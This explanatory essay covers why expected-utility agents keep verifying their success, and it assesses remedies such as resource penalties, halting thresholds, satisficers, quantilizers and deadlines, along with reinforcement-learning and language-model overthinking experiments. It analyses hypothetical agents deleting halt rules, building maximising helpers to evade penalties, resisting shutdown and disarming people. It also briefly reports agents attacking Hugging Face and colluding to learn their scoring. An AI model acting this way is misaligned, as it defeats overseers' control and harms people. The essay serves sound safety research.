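A designer could set the paperclip agent's credence to 1 when it finishes a batch, and add the rule that ties go to halting. The agent would then stop. If 1% of batches were faulty, it would leave all of those faults in place. Waiting until after the four clean checks in the earlier example would reduce the figure to about one in a million. (A rule that halts the agent at a set probability would leave its beliefs alone, but has problems of its own.)

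An agent with a credence of 1 in its own success cannot learn that it has failed, and the error can spread to its other beliefs. Suppose a camera has a 0.1% chance of being broken. A working camera raises an alarm only for faulty batches, while a broken one raises an alarm for every batch. After an alarm, an agent that began with a 1% doubt about its batch assigns a 91% probability to a fault. An agent that was certain its batch was good concludes that the camera is broken. If a second camera also raises an alarm, the agent concludes that the second camera is broken too.

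An agent that is certain of its goal can do just as badly. In an example from the Hear This Idea interview, an agent learns a video game in which a star is always on the right. If it becomes certain that its goal is to go right, it will keep going right when the star appears on the left, even if this earns it nothing. An agent that still considered both goals possible, getting the star and going right, could try one and correct itself. Cohen expects agents that rule out goals that could still be correct to be less capable.

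A strong bias about where reward comes from might stop an agent from ever testing whether it can tamper with its camera. The bias need not be absolute. If an agent starts with odds of a trillion to one against a theory, twelve independent pieces of evidence that each favour the theory by ten to one would bring the odds to even. But if a test uses no resources and the agent could benefit from the answer, the agent has a reason to run it even when the odds are a trillion to one against the theory.

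BoMAI avoids that problem by using only its most probable model when it chooses its own actions, though it updates the probabilities of many models. A paperclip agent built this way would plan as if its batch were certainly good until evidence made a fault more likely than not. This means it would ignore a 40% chance of a fault. BoMAI partly makes up for this by handing whole episodes to a human mentor, more often when it expects to learn more from them.

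## Proposed ways to make the agent stop, and whether they hold

Making the agent falsely certain that it has succeeded stops it from checking but damages its judgement. Other proposals leave its beliefs unchanged and alter either what it values or how it chooses between actions.

### A price on resources

The most direct remedy is to make resources matter to the agent. Suppose the designer subtracts a penalty λ from the paperclip agent's utility for every gram of material it uses:

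U = (1 if there are 32 good clips, otherwise 0) − λ × grams used

The penalty limits the agent's total resource use, whatever checks it invents. An agent with residual doubt d can gain at most d from all further checks, so it will never choose a plan in which it expects to use more than d/λ grams on them. If λ is one millionth, the limit is 10 kilograms when the doubt is 1% and one gram when the doubt is one in a million. The limit also applies to the agent in the earlier example whose checks kept needing fewer resources, so that agent might never stop checking but would use very little.

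A fixed allowance is cruder than a penalty λ on resource use. An agent that may use a tonne of steel without penalty will use all of it if every gram helps a little. The penalty makes the agent stop sooner, but the designer has to set λ sensibly. If each clip weighs a gram and λ is above 1/32, the agent won't make any clips.

A penalty on further checks can deter the agent only if the agent wants to avoid it. Gallow observes that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so we can't say what an action costs an agent without assuming something about its desires. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) reaches a similar conclusion with a model that divides the universe into regions where an agent can use or gain resources. In the model, having more resources never leaves the agent worse off, so the agent takes any action that adds to its stock unless its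 utility function gives it a specific reason not to.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares also describe a "cheap lunch", a plan that ties up resources for a while but eventually returns them all. Their example is building solar panels, which use energy at first and return it later. If the designer penalizes only a net fall in the agent's stock of energy, the agent can cover a desert with panels without penalty. Penalizing the agent for everything it takes, including the desert, closes this loophole.

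A second goal can make the agent stop checking, but only if it needs the resources that the checks would use. An agent that also wanted as many staples as possible would stop inspecting its clips once the steel was more useful as staples, but it would then turn all the steel into staples. A goal of leaving something alone, such as a forest, avoids this problem for the thing it protects. But Benson-Tilsen and Soares warn that an agent may interfere with the region where people live even if its utility function gives weight to the state of that region.

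### Work done on the agent's behalf

A penalty on resource use is easy to evade if it covers only what the agent itself uses. The agent could use 100 grams of steel to build an inspection robot and let the robot use a thousand tonnes. At a penalty of one millionth of a unit of utility per gram, the agent would lose only 0.0001. Rewarding the agent for halting quickly would have the same problem, because it could halt at once and leave the robot running.

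The penalty on resource use therefore has to cover everything done on the agent's behalf, which is hard to define. If it covers only machines that the agent has programmed, the agent can persuade a person to program one. A penalty on all the resources that anyone uses as a result of the agent's existence would be far too broad. If a customer who likes the clips decided to open a stationery shop, for example, the shop's resources would count against the agent, so the agent would have a reason to stop the customer.

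The designer could penalize the agent only for increases over what people would have used if it had done nothing, and give no credit for reductions. The agent would then gain nothing by cutting ordinary consumption, though it would still have a reason to prevent the shop. It would also have to estimate the baseline, which it could not observe. A penalty on resource use can therefore end the checking, but only if the designer solves the separate problem of how to count that use.

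### Halting at a set probability

Instead of penalizing resource use, a designer can set a confidence level at which the agent must stop. For example, the program could halt the agent once its credence in success reaches 0.95.

A rule that stops the agent once its credence reaches 0.95 can work even if the agent isn't certain what its credence is. The program compares a stored number with 0.95 and exits, much as an electric kettle switches off without estimating the probability that its water has boiled. The agent would need to check its credence, and then check that check, only if it had to know that it was 95% sure before stopping.

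The regress does return if the designer writes the threshold into the utility function, so that the agent receives a utility of 1 for having a credence of at least 0.95. Its utility then depends on the state of its own memory, which it can doubt. Like any agent that values its own credence, it may also find it easier to edit the number than to inspect the clips. "Be 95% sure" could describe either this design or one that keeps the threshold out of the utility function.

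A halting line has a different weakness. The agent is still a maximiser until the line takes effect, so it has a reason to delete it. Stopping at a credence of 0.95 would leave a 5% chance of failure that further checks could reduce to, say, 0.1%, which makes deleting the line worth 0.049 to the agent. The agent will halt as intended if it doesn't know about the line or can't do anything about it. But preventing it from editing its own code may not be enough, because an agent that knows about the line might build a second machine to carry on after it halts.

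The wording of the threshold also matters. If an agent had to keep its credence at exactly 0.95, almost any new evidence would move it off target. To hold it there, the agent might seal off the clips and attach a device with a slightly less than 5% chance of destroying them. Requiring a credence of at least 0.95 removes this incentive.

The design must also specify what the agent does when it can't reach the threshold. If it acts only when it can get to 95%, it will ignore an easy repair that would raise the chance of success from 50% to 55%. If it keeps trying to raise that chance until it reaches 95%, it acts as a maximiser whenever 95% is out of reach. For example, if a flood has ruined most of its steel and its credence can approach 94% but never pass it, the agent would never halt and would keep using resources for ever smaller gains.

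### Satisficers that turn into maximisers

A more thorough change is to drop maximising. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, considers an agent that accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches a target. If its utility is the number of paperclips and its target is 9, being 90% sure of having made ten is enough, since 0.9 × 10 = 9. It then has no need to make more clips or keep counting.

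Armstrong worries that a satisficer could reach its target by turning itself into a maximiser. Creating a maximiser yields at least as much expected utility as creating another satisficer. If working out a good plan is hard and rewriting its own code is easy, the satisficer may rewrite itself and leave the planning to the resulting maximiser.

Several readers replied that a satisficer that could already reach its target would have no reason to change, but another reader gave a case in which it would. Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips, is about to go on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 clips. If she wins, she is offered 9, and if she turns those down she gets 10. Sally knows she would accept the 9, so she expects ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5 clips, which is below her target. As a maximiser she would hold out for the 10 and expect 9, which meets her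 target, so she has a reason to rewrite herself as one before the toss.

Sally could also meet her target by deciding in advance to refuse the 9 and sticking to that decision. Armstrong concludes that a satisficer able to commit to whole plans would often behave like a maximiser. But Sally has to behave like one here only because 9 is the highest average any plan could give her. With a target of 8.5, she could take the first prize and stop.

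The title of Armstrong's post is a little too strong, because a satisficer need not want to become a maximiser. But it has no reason to avoid becoming one or building one. A participant in the discussion points out that creating a maximising helper is often an easy way to reach a target, and that the helper may keep gathering resources after the target is met. Banning such helpers would require a definition of "maximiser" that also covered anything similar enough to be dangerous, and nobody in the discussion offers one.

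Much therefore depends on how the agent chooses between acceptable plans, which the definition of a satisficer doesn't specify. Choosing at random may not be safe. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) finds that many kinds of decision-maker tend to keep their options open, including some that don't maximise anything. In one example, the video-game character Pac-Man can die at once, or survive and reach either a cherry or an apple. An agent that picks one of the three outcomes at random survives two times out of three, because two of the outcomes require survival. If most of the acceptable plans for making paperclips involved acquiring a steelworks, an agent that picked a plan at random would usually acquire one.

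Turner and Tadepalli's result does not apply to an agent that makes the same choice however its settings are changed. This suggests that a better tie-breaking rule would be to halt whenever halting is acceptable. The agent would still need another rule to follow until it has made its clips.

Requiring that the agent's expected utility never fall below the target once it has reached it doesn't help much. According to Armstrong, the agent would then blind itself or turn itself off as soon as it reached the target, because without new information its expected utility could not fall. The paperclip agent's designer wanted it to turn itself off, but if it blinded itself instead, its robots might keep running with nobody watching them.

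A gamble that will almost certainly fail can also meet a target for expected utility. A plan with a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of making 10¹⁰¹ paperclips has an expected yield of ten clips, so it satisfies an agent whose target is nine. An agent whose utility stopped rising at nine clips would reject the gamble, but if it maximised that utility, it would again keep counting its clips. Applying the target to a goal worth either 0 or 1 avoids both problems, because expected utility then equals the probability of success and a large payoff can't make up for a tiny chance.

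*Aspiration based non maximizing AI agent designs* introduces a related approach. Its simplest kind of goal is to make the expected value of some variable equal a target. An agent aiming for an expected 32 clips would have no reason to aim for more. But an even chance of making 0 or 64 clips would also meet the target, so a designer who wanted reliability would have to specify more than the average.

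### The broomstick's task

Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* applies a threshold to the enchanted broom example, which Soares also uses. It defines a task as a goal that an agent can satisfy as fully as possible by acting on a limited region of space, for a limited time and with limited effort, so making as many paperclips as possible is not a task.

Suppose the broom's utility is 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full by 1pm, and 0 otherwise. As with Soares's broom, another bucket always makes success slightly more likely, even though the goal looks like a task, with a cauldron in one place, a deadline, and a maximum utility of 1. For every plan there is a slightly better one that takes more effort, so the broom keeps adding water and floods the workshop.

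Arbital proposes changing what counts as an acceptable plan. The broom should carry out a plan with at least a 95% chance of filling the cauldron at least 90% full. Lowering the required water level to 80% would make the task easier, but a maximising broom would have just as much reason to keep checking. The 95% threshold breaks the endless series of checks, because a plan with a 99.9% chance of success satisfies the rule no better than one with a 96% chance.

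The rule removes the pressure to do more but doesn't forbid it. The broom is still allowed to flood the whole workshop, since that would also fill the cauldron with at least 95% probability. It is also allowed to destroy the world after 1pm, because the rule covers nothing that happens then. Arbital treats these as separate problems, which need limits on effort and on side effects.

Even if the broom's overall task is well designed, its subprocesses can have open-ended goals. A subprocess that tries to make its memory as efficient as possible has no natural stopping point, however sure the broom is that the cauldron is full. A designer would therefore have to look for open-ended goals throughout the system.

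### Doing a job without doing it to excess

Arbital's *Mild optimization* names the property that the broom's rule still lacks. A mildly optimising agent asked to paint one car pink would paint it and stop, rather than keep working for tiny improvements in its score.

An agent required to keep its side effects low could go to extremes to bring them down to zero. It might repaint the car's surroundings to hide the change, or track down every drop of spilled paint. The harder it tried, the more likely it would be to find a flaw in its designer's measure of side effects. Arbital therefore recommends combining a small, achievable goal, a penalty for side effects and mild optimisation, so that the agent gets its side effects fairly low and then stops trying to reduce them.

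Nobody has a precise definition of mildness that survives self-modification. Arbital describes a satisficer as reflectively consistent, because it approves of building another satisficer, but not reflectively stable, because it may equally approve of building a maximiser. The agent's own effort can't be the measure of mildness either. A clever, lazy person might build a machine to do a job because that was less work. If a mild agent could do the same, its own effort could be small however hard the machine then tried.

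The problem can also arise inside a single agent. At many steps in its reasoning, taking the highest-ranked solution is as easy as taking a random good one. An agent may therefore satisfice in its final decision while maximising in many of the steps that lead to it.

### Quantilizers

The best-developed proposal for mild optimisation is the "quantilizer", from Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It starts with a base distribution, which lists possible actions and gives each a probability, such as the probability that a person in the same position would take it. The agent ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top-ranked ones that together make up a fraction q of the total probability, and picks one of these at random in proportion to its base probability. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which summarises Taylor's work, describes the result as a compromise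 between a human and a maximiser.

The random choice limits how often the agent can do anything unusual. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states the limit as

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

where D(a) is the base probability of action a and Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer takes it. Now let h(a) be the harm that action a does to things its utility function leaves out, such as the steelworks, and let k be the average harm under the base distribution. If no action has negative harm, then

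Σ Q(a) × h(a) ≤ Σ (D(a) / q) × h(a) = k / q

An agent that picks from the best tenth of actions does, on average, at most ten times as much harm as the people it is modelled on, and one that picks from the best hundredth at most a hundred times as much. The designer doesn't need to know which actions are harmful or list every resource whose use should be penalized.

Suppose the base distribution describes what a factory worker might do after finishing a batch of paperclips:

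| Action | Base probability | Probability that the batch ends up good | Harm to everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes home | 60% | 0.99 | 0 |
| Glances over the clips | 30% | 0.995 | 0 |
| Inspects and repairs the batch | 9.99% | 0.999 | 0 |
| Seizes a power station to run better tests | 0.01% | 0.999999 | 1,000 |

The last two actions together make up exactly the best 10%, so a quantilizer with q = 0.1 inspects the batch 99.9% of the time and seizes the power station 0.1% of the time.

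| Agent | Chance of seizing the power station | Probability of a good batch | Average harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitates the worker (q = 1) | 0.01% | 0.9924 | 0.1 |
| Quantilizer with q = 0.1 | 0.1% | 0.9990 | 1 |
| Quantilizer with q = 0.01 | 1% | 0.9990 | 10 |
| Maximiser | 100% | 0.999999 | 1,000 |

Reducing q from 0.1 to 0.01 adds only about nine millionths to the probability of a good batch but multiplies the average harm by ten. The quantilizer stops checking at about the point where a careful worker would, because few workers do more. It also has less reason than a satisficer to create a maximiser because, as MIRI points out, maximising can be a good way to satisfice without being a good way to quantilize. If the worker would almost never hand the job over to a maximiser, the quantilizer will rarely do so either.

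### When the quantilizer's guarantee fails

A factor of ten is reassuring only if the base distribution is already fairly safe. If one worker in a hundred would seize the power station, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would always do it. MIRI also reports Taylor's finding that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated situations.

This is because the factors multiply. If the agent makes ten choices in a row, each from the best tenth of actions, a particular sequence can be up to ten billion times as likely as it would be for the worker. A takeover in ten steps, each only slightly unusual, could become a real danger. Choosing one plan for the whole day keeps the factor at ten, but the designer then has to know how likely a worker is to follow each complete plan, which is harder to learn than the likelihood of each single action.

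The guarantee also assumes that anything left out of the utility function can only make matters worse. Carey examines what happens without this assumption. Suppose the worker sometimes does great harm by accident but also does great good in ways that nobody has written down, such as training apprentices. The good could offset the harm, so the worker's average harm would look small. A quantilizer might drop the training and keep the accidents. Carey proves that if unwritten gains and losses can both be arbitrarily large, only exact imitation has any guarantee. If the losses are limited but the gains are not, the best guarantee comes from either imitating or maximising, depending on the numbers.

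When the effects left out of the utility function can only be bad, no other method has a better guarantee than quantilization. *Explained simply quantilizers* considers this theorem more important than the general idea of staying close to a safe way of behaving, which developers already use when they train language models on human feedback. *When to use quantilization* explains that adding a penalty for unusual actions to the utility function and maximising the total is not enough, because the agent still tends to settle on one action. If that action does a great deal of hidden harm, the agent will take it every time.

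Carey also tried quantilizers in three simple computer games whose stated reward was a poor guide to what the designer wanted. In one, an agent had to make a simulated robot hop forward but was rewarded for leaning forward, and an ordinary learning agent leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers did better than reward-maximising agents at the intended task in all three games. In the hopping game, a quantilizer that imitated the best hundredth of human attempts also clearly beat agents that just imitated people. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than those imitators in the other two games, including pinball, the only one of the three to which the theoretical guarantee applied.

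For the paperclip agent, imitation would often be good enough, since factory workers know when to stop inspecting paperclips. A quantilizer is more useful when people do a job moderately well and a modest improvement would be valuable. It is less useful for a job that no person could do, because the base distribution would contain few or no good actions.

### As soon as possible

Designers can also limit the time in which success counts. Gallow's agent that has to deliver milk as soon as possible seems safe because gathering resources would delay the delivery.

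This is true until the milk arrives. Afterwards the agent can still doubt whether it has delivered the milk, and checking no longer delays anything, so it could convert the whole planet into computers to make sure.

Whether it would do so depends on what late milk is worth. Suppose the milk has a value of 1 if it arrives immediately and loses half its value every hour. The agent thinks there is a 0.001 chance that it left the milk at the wrong house. A check that would catch nine out of ten such mistakes and lead to a new delivery after an hour is worth 0.001 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.00045. If the new delivery came after a day, the check would still be worth about 5 × 10⁻¹¹. The check's value falls as the delay grows but never reaches zero, so an agent that loses nothing by checking would continue.

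"As soon as possible" therefore encourages the agent to deliver first and check later. It sets no time after which a second delivery would be pointless.

### A deadline

The goal "Deliver the milk within the next ten minutes" does set a time after which nothing the agent does can change whether it succeeded. The agent may still be as unsure as before, but checking can't improve the result, just as it can't for the agent whose customer has already collected the clips.

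Like the agent certain of success, this agent is then indifferent between all its options, so it needs the rule to halt when options tie. The rule works better here because doubt about whether the milk arrived no longer breaks the tie.

Doubt about the time can still keep the agent checking after a deadline, because it can't be completely certain that its clock is right, any more than it can be certain of its memories. Suppose it gives a one-in-a-million chance to the deadline not having passed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance to the milk being at the wrong house. If these doubts are independent, a perfect check followed by a quick new delivery would be worth up to one billionth of the reward for a delivery. An agent that maximises expected reward and loses nothing by checking would still check. A very small penalty for using resources would outweigh that gain, and a timer outside the agent's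 control would stop the agent by cutting off its power. A deadline is therefore much more convincing when combined with one of these measures than alone.

A deadline also does not restrain the agent before the time runs out. Arbital's maximising broom has until 1pm, and it still floods the workshop by then. How much an agent can use in ten minutes depends on how powerful it is, not on how its goal is worded. A radio signal can travel 90 million kilometres and back in that time, so physics alone would not stop the agent from reaching anything on Earth. A weak agent would only manage to check the doorstep again, while a very capable one that controlled a large network of machines might use all of them.

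Processes the agent starts before the deadline may also continue after it. If the agent builds self-copying robots at minute nine to help with its checks, their work is useless to it after minute ten, but it gains nothing by designing them to stop then. The designer still has to limit side effects, as with the broom that is free to destroy the world after 1pm.

### A goal that comes round every year

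A repeated goal might restrain the agent even before each deadline. Suppose the agent has to make exactly ten million paperclips every year. It could take over all the planet's resources to recount this year's clips, but that might interfere with making next year's. People might fight back and win, digging up the Earth's crust might set off a geological disaster, or there might be a creator who would be angry about it. Even if each of these is unlikely, after thousands of recounts it could still be more likely than the count still being wrong.

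Suppose each successful year is worth 1, the agent expects to work for another 1,000 years, and a huge recount would raise this year's chance of success by one billionth. If the recount has a probability r of ending production permanently, its expected loss is about 1,000 × r, so it is a bad idea if r is greater than one in a trillion. Almost any action that antagonised all of humanity would carry a greater risk than that.

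But the same thousand years give the agent a reason to protect itself. Suppose there is already a one-in-ten-thousand chance each year that people will shut it down for good. The agent can then expect about 952 successful years, and reducing the chance to one in a hundred thousand would raise this to about 995. The gain of 43 years is tens of billions of times the gain from the recount, so the agent could accept a much greater risk to obtain it.

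An agent too weak to defeat people would probably do best to leave them alone and make paperclips. An agent that could disarm people with little risk would have a stronger reason to do so than one with a single deadline, because the latter has nothing to protect after its deadline.

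## What experiments on learning systems show

Real learning systems are weaker and less tidy than the idealised agents in these arguments, but some face a similar choice between acting and checking. In one group of experiments, reinforcement-learning agents are penalised for looking at their reward, or sometimes cannot see it at all. In another, researchers measure how long language models, the programs behind chatbots, keep working after they have found an answer.

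### Paying to see a reward

An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent sees its reward after every action. In *Active Reinforcement Learning*, Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020) study an agent that picks an action at each step and also decides whether to look at the resulting reward. The agent earns the reward whether or not it looks, and its objective is the total reward minus a fixed amount c for each look. This suits tasks in which measuring the reward is expensive. In a clinical trial, for instance, the reward depends on how patients do, and measuring that can take costly medical tests.

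The simplest version is a row of slot machines whose average payouts the agent doesn't know. It plays a known number of rounds, n. Krueger and colleagues measure its regret against a player who always chose the best machine and never paid to look:

Regret = E[Σ (μ* − R_t + c × Q_t)]

The sum runs over the rounds. μ* is the best machine's average payout, R_t is the agent's payout in round t, and Q_t is 1 if the agent looks in that round and 0 if it doesn't.

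The best strategy is to look every round up to some point and then never again. If the agent doesn't look in one round because looking isn't worth c, it starts the next with the same information and one fewer round in which to use anything it learns, so looking still isn't worth c. The agent therefore stops looking while it is still unsure which machine is best, as the theory of stopping predicts when c is constant.

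Calculating exactly when to stop checking is hard. If each machine either pays or doesn't, the calculation takes on the order of n^(2K) steps for K machines and n rounds, which comes to 10^48 for six machines and 10,000 rounds. An agent that considers only its next check tends to stop too early, because a single payout seldom changes which machine appears best.

Krueger and colleagues therefore propose a rule of thumb. The agent estimates m, the number of looks in a row that it would take for the second-best machine to draw level with the leader. It pays for another look only if

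c × m < α × (expected loss from choosing the leader in every remaining round)

where α is a setting that the designer chooses. Suppose c is 2, m is 10 and α is 1, and the agent expects to lose 0.05 per round by committing to the leader. With 1,000 rounds left, the expected loss is 50, which is more than 20, so the agent looks. With 300 rounds left, the expected loss is 15, so it commits.

In simulations of 10,000 rounds with penalties of 2 and 50 for looking, this rule never quite outperformed the other methods, but it handled changes in the penalty better. Two of the other methods didn't take the penalty into account and sometimes performed badly as a result.

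Krueger and colleagues also tested agents that move between states. One environment was shaped like a Y, with a long corridor leading to a fork. Looking was useful only in the two states at the fork, because the agent would pass through the others whatever it learned about them. Methods that estimated the value of information separately for each state did better here than those that didn't. In a simple chain of ten states, however, the same methods looked too often and did worse overall. When looking carried a large penalty, an agent that never looked did remarkably well in the chain. All the experiments used very small environments, and Krueger and colleagues call them limited in scope.

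### A button that reveals the reward

Krueger's agents can always see a reward if they accept a penalty. *Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) considers agents that sometimes cannot see the reward at all. It uses the monitored Markov decision process, a framework that Parisi and others had recently introduced. In a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, the agent's current state and action determine its reward and the probabilities of what happens next. The monitored version adds a monitor, a second process that controls whether the agent sees the reward. The monitor might be a sensor with a battery or a supervisor who goes home in the evening. When it hides the reward, the agent receives a blank instead of a number, but the reward still counts towards its total.

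One of their examples is a corridor with a small coin at the left end and a large coin at the right end. The agent doesn't know what either coin is worth. A button switches on the monitor, at a price. A common way to make agents explore is optimism, which means assuming that anything untried is very good. In this corridor an optimistic agent behaves as follows:

1. It starts one cell away from the small coin and assumes that both coins are worth the same large amount.
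2. It walks left, because the small coin is nearer.
3. It collects the coin with the monitor off, so it sees a blank.
4. The blank gives it no reason to lower its estimate, so on the next attempt both coins still look equally good and the small one is still nearer.
5. It never pushes the button, because it already assumes the best about both coins and pushing would only reduce its total.

The agent collects the small coin forever. If it could see its rewards, it would find at step 3 that the small coin gives less reward than it expected, and it would go on to try the large one. The best policy is to walk to the large coin without pushing the button, but the agent can discover this only by pushing the button first.

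This agent has the opposite fault to the paperclip agent. It never checks, even though it could resolve a large doubt with a small sacrifice. A maximiser with sensible credences would compare whole plans and see that making that sacrifice for the button now could lead to larger coins later. The optimistic agent doesn't make this comparison because it treats its best guess about each coin as fact.

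Parisi and colleagues separate looking from earning. Their agent counts how often it has tried each action in each state, including the states in which the monitor is on. At step t it finds the least-tried combination, with count N, and calculates

β = log t / N

If β is above a fixed threshold, the agent tries that combination, whatever reward it expects. Otherwise it takes the best action it knows. This rule eventually leads it to push the button.

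They tested the method in several small grid worlds where the large coin was worth 1 and the small coins 0.1. The simplest monitor hid non-zero rewards at random half the time, and the most complex had to be unlocked with a correct series of actions that each reduced the agent's reward. With other monitors, the agent lost 0.2 each time it asked to see a reward, or 0.2 for each step it left the monitor on. Over 100 runs of each combination of world and monitor, only their method found the best policy in the vast majority of runs for every combination. The optimistic agent did best in predictable worlds where it could see every reward, but it failed even with the random monitor.

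In all of these worlds, the best policy doesn't use the monitor, so an agent that has learned this policy and acts on it makes no checks. During training, though, the agents kept checking rewards after they had already learned the policy. Parisi and colleagues say this happened because β had not yet fallen to the threshold.

Even after meeting the threshold, the agent would check less often but never stop completely, because the threshold keeps rising. Suppose it requires 20 tries of every combination by step 10,000, 30 by step 1,000,000, and 40 by step 100,000,000. The agent keeps checking because of a formula that counts steps and tries. The formula doesn't include the agent's credence or the value of what it might learn.

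### Rewards that never appear

Some rewards stay hidden whatever the agent does, as in the work on imperceptible rewards. Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, point out that one kind of optimistic agent will try forever to see them. It adds a bonus to the estimated reward of each action in each state, proportional to

1 / √N

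where N is the number of times it has seen that reward. After 100 sightings the bonus is a tenth of what it was after one. If the reward never appears, N doesn't grow and the bonus never shrinks, so the agent keeps coming back.

Of the agents in these experiments, the optimistic agent comes closest to the paperclip agent, which never stops checking, but it keeps checking for a different reason. Its formula favors returning to whatever it is still uncertain about, so it repeats even a test that cannot give it any information. The paperclip agent would ignore such a test.

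Kazemipour and colleagues replace the optimism with pessimism, so their agent assumes the worst about any reward it has never seen. In their illustration, going right leads to a snake and going up leads to gold bars. Going left leads either to a snake or to a treasure chest worth more than the gold, but the agent can never see which. After enough attempts, it stops going left and takes the gold, even if the chest was there all along.

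An agent that was always pessimistic would also give up on rewards that are merely hard to see. The algorithm therefore sets aside some episodes purely for looking. In these, the agent uses an upper estimate of the probability that an attempt will reveal the reward. After n failed attempts this estimate is

1 − e^(−b/n)

where b is a positive constant. If b is 3, the estimate is 26% after 10 failures, 3% after 100 and 0.3% after 1,000. Like the paperclip agent's residual doubt, it never reaches zero.

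The number of episodes set aside limits the search. Kazemipour and colleagues prove a guarantee for a version in which this number is fixed, so the agent eventually stops searching. In the version they tested, the number grows with the logarithm of the total number of episodes. With a natural logarithm, that would allow about 7 search episodes in the first thousand and about 14 in the first million.

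In one test world, a treasure chest gives a reward of 1, some gold bars give 0.1 and a snake gives −10. Several other cells also give −10, but the agent never sees that reward. The agent can switch a monitor on or off with a button, and it loses 0.2 per step while the monitor is on. Across 30 runs, the new algorithm learned to walk around the cells with hidden rewards to reach the chest, and to switch off the monitor if it was on at the start. It learned this more slowly when the monitor showed rewards only one time in twenty, but it still succeeded. The 2024 method by Parisi and colleagues kept entering the cells with hidden rewards, because it had no observed rewards to correct its random initial guesses about them.

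The new algorithm did clearly better than the older one on 43 of 48 benchmark tasks and about as well on the other five. Kazemipour and colleagues note that the older method would also eventually learn to avoid hidden rewards if its first guesses were pessimistic. So it failed with the blank cells because of what it assumed about unseen rewards, not because of how it searched for them.

All of these agents store their estimates in tables, which is practical only in small worlds. In *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026) use neural networks instead. Their agent is a simulated robot that looks after eight plants on a grid of 100 cells. It earns 1 for watering a dry plant and loses 1 for watering a wet one. One network learns from the rewards the robot sees and predicts the ones it doesn't. The robots came close to the best possible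 behaviour even in some worlds where certain rewards were never visible and an agent with a table therefore could not learn that behaviour.

An agent that can predict its reward well has less need to observe it, but its predictions can be wrong in situations where it has never seen a reward. For example, a robot that has seen rewards only for watering ferns might also water a cactus. Mohammedalamen and Bowling reduce this risk by sampling several reward models and training the agent to do better under those that predict the worst results. The robot would still be unsure about the cactus, but it would choose actions that have tolerable results even if the worse predictions are right.

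### Language models that pay for information

Language models can face the same trade-off when a task puts a price on information. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) compares a model before and after further reinforcement learning on such tasks. In one task, the model has to choose among 14 candidates and can pay to inspect them. Before the extra training, it found a candidate worth 93.29 in the first few inspections, but inspected all the others before choosing it. The inspections cost 134 in total, so it finished with −40.71. After the training, it found the same candidate, stopped after eight inspections that cost 27 in total, and finished with 66.29.

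The last six inspections used up 107 units, more than the best candidate was worth, and changed nothing. The trained model's written reasoning compares what another inspection would use up with the chance of finding something much better, much as the rule for the next check prescribes.

The training did not simply teach the model to check less. In another task, the model had to stock a shelf over seven periods. Before training, it committed early and later did not have enough left for the item it wanted. After training, it inspected all eight items before planning all seven periods. Each comparison is a single example, so they do not show how often the model makes either mistake.

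A model may also be unsure how its work will be scored, which is closer to doubt about the reward function than to doubt about the facts. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In a later report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that agents unsure how they would be scored had collaborated extensively to learn how the scoring worked.

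### Checking an answer already found

Many recent language models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. When such a model solves a mathematics problem, its goal is bounded, because the right answer earns full marks. Researchers use "overthinking" to mean reasoning that continues after the model has what it needs to answer.

*Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) looks for the earliest step at which a model's provisional answer matches its final one. In five reasoning models, between 41% and 52% of the reasoning tokens (words or parts of words) came after that step. The strongest of the five, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, used over half of its tokens to verify, rephrase or rederive its answer. The method compares provisional answers only with the model's own final answer, which could be wrong.

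*DyCon* (2026) uses another language model to find the reasoning step where the correct answer first appears. For a typical problem, this step came in the first third to half of the reasoning, but its position varied widely between problems.

*Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) reports that most reasoning models with publicly available weights show "over-verification". They work towards the right answer and then keep validating it well after they have adequate confidence, much like the paperclip agent with its finished batch. The paper also describes a more exploratory pattern, in which a model tries several lines of reasoning and sometimes returns to an answer it had abandoned. Arriving at the same answer twice makes it more credible, but somewhat less than two independent calculations would, because the same network produced both lines of reasoning and they may share an error.

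How models overthink varies with the kind of problem. *Exposing Weaknesses of Large Reasoning Models through Graph Algorithm Problems* (2026) finds that models solving problems about networks of connected points seldom write much after they reach the correct answer, but spend a substantial part of their reasoning checking earlier steps. Models can evidently do a lot of checking before they reach an answer, and counting only the tokens written afterward would miss it.

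Counting tokens after the first correct answer also relies on hindsight, because the researcher knows the answer is correct and the model does not. Suppose a model is 90% sure of its answer and makes one sensible check. Nine times out of ten, the check finds nothing and its tokens count as overthinking, as they would for a perfectly rational agent. *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* (2026) allows for this by measuring from the first correct answer without assuming that everything after it is redundant. Figures such as 41% to 52% therefore show how much models write after first reaching the correct answer, but not how much of it is wasted.

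Measuring overthinking from the first correct answer also doesn't work for questions that have no answer. *Dynamic Rollout Editing* puts the starting point at the end of the reasoning in such cases, so a model that kept repeating the same reasoning on an impossible question would show no overthinking. The method in *Stop When Reasoning Converges* could at least detect a model that settled on a reply early and then kept generating arguments for it.

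### When a check makes the answer worse

Most of the paperclip agent's inspections were harmless, but re-examining a correct answer can lead a model to abandon it. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) distinguishes verbose overthinking, which uses extra tokens without changing the answer, from harmful overthinking, in which the model reaches the correct answer but ends with a wrong one.

Whether a check is worth making then depends on how often it corrects wrong answers and how often it spoils right ones. Suppose a check corrects 30% of wrong answers and overturns 4% of right ones:

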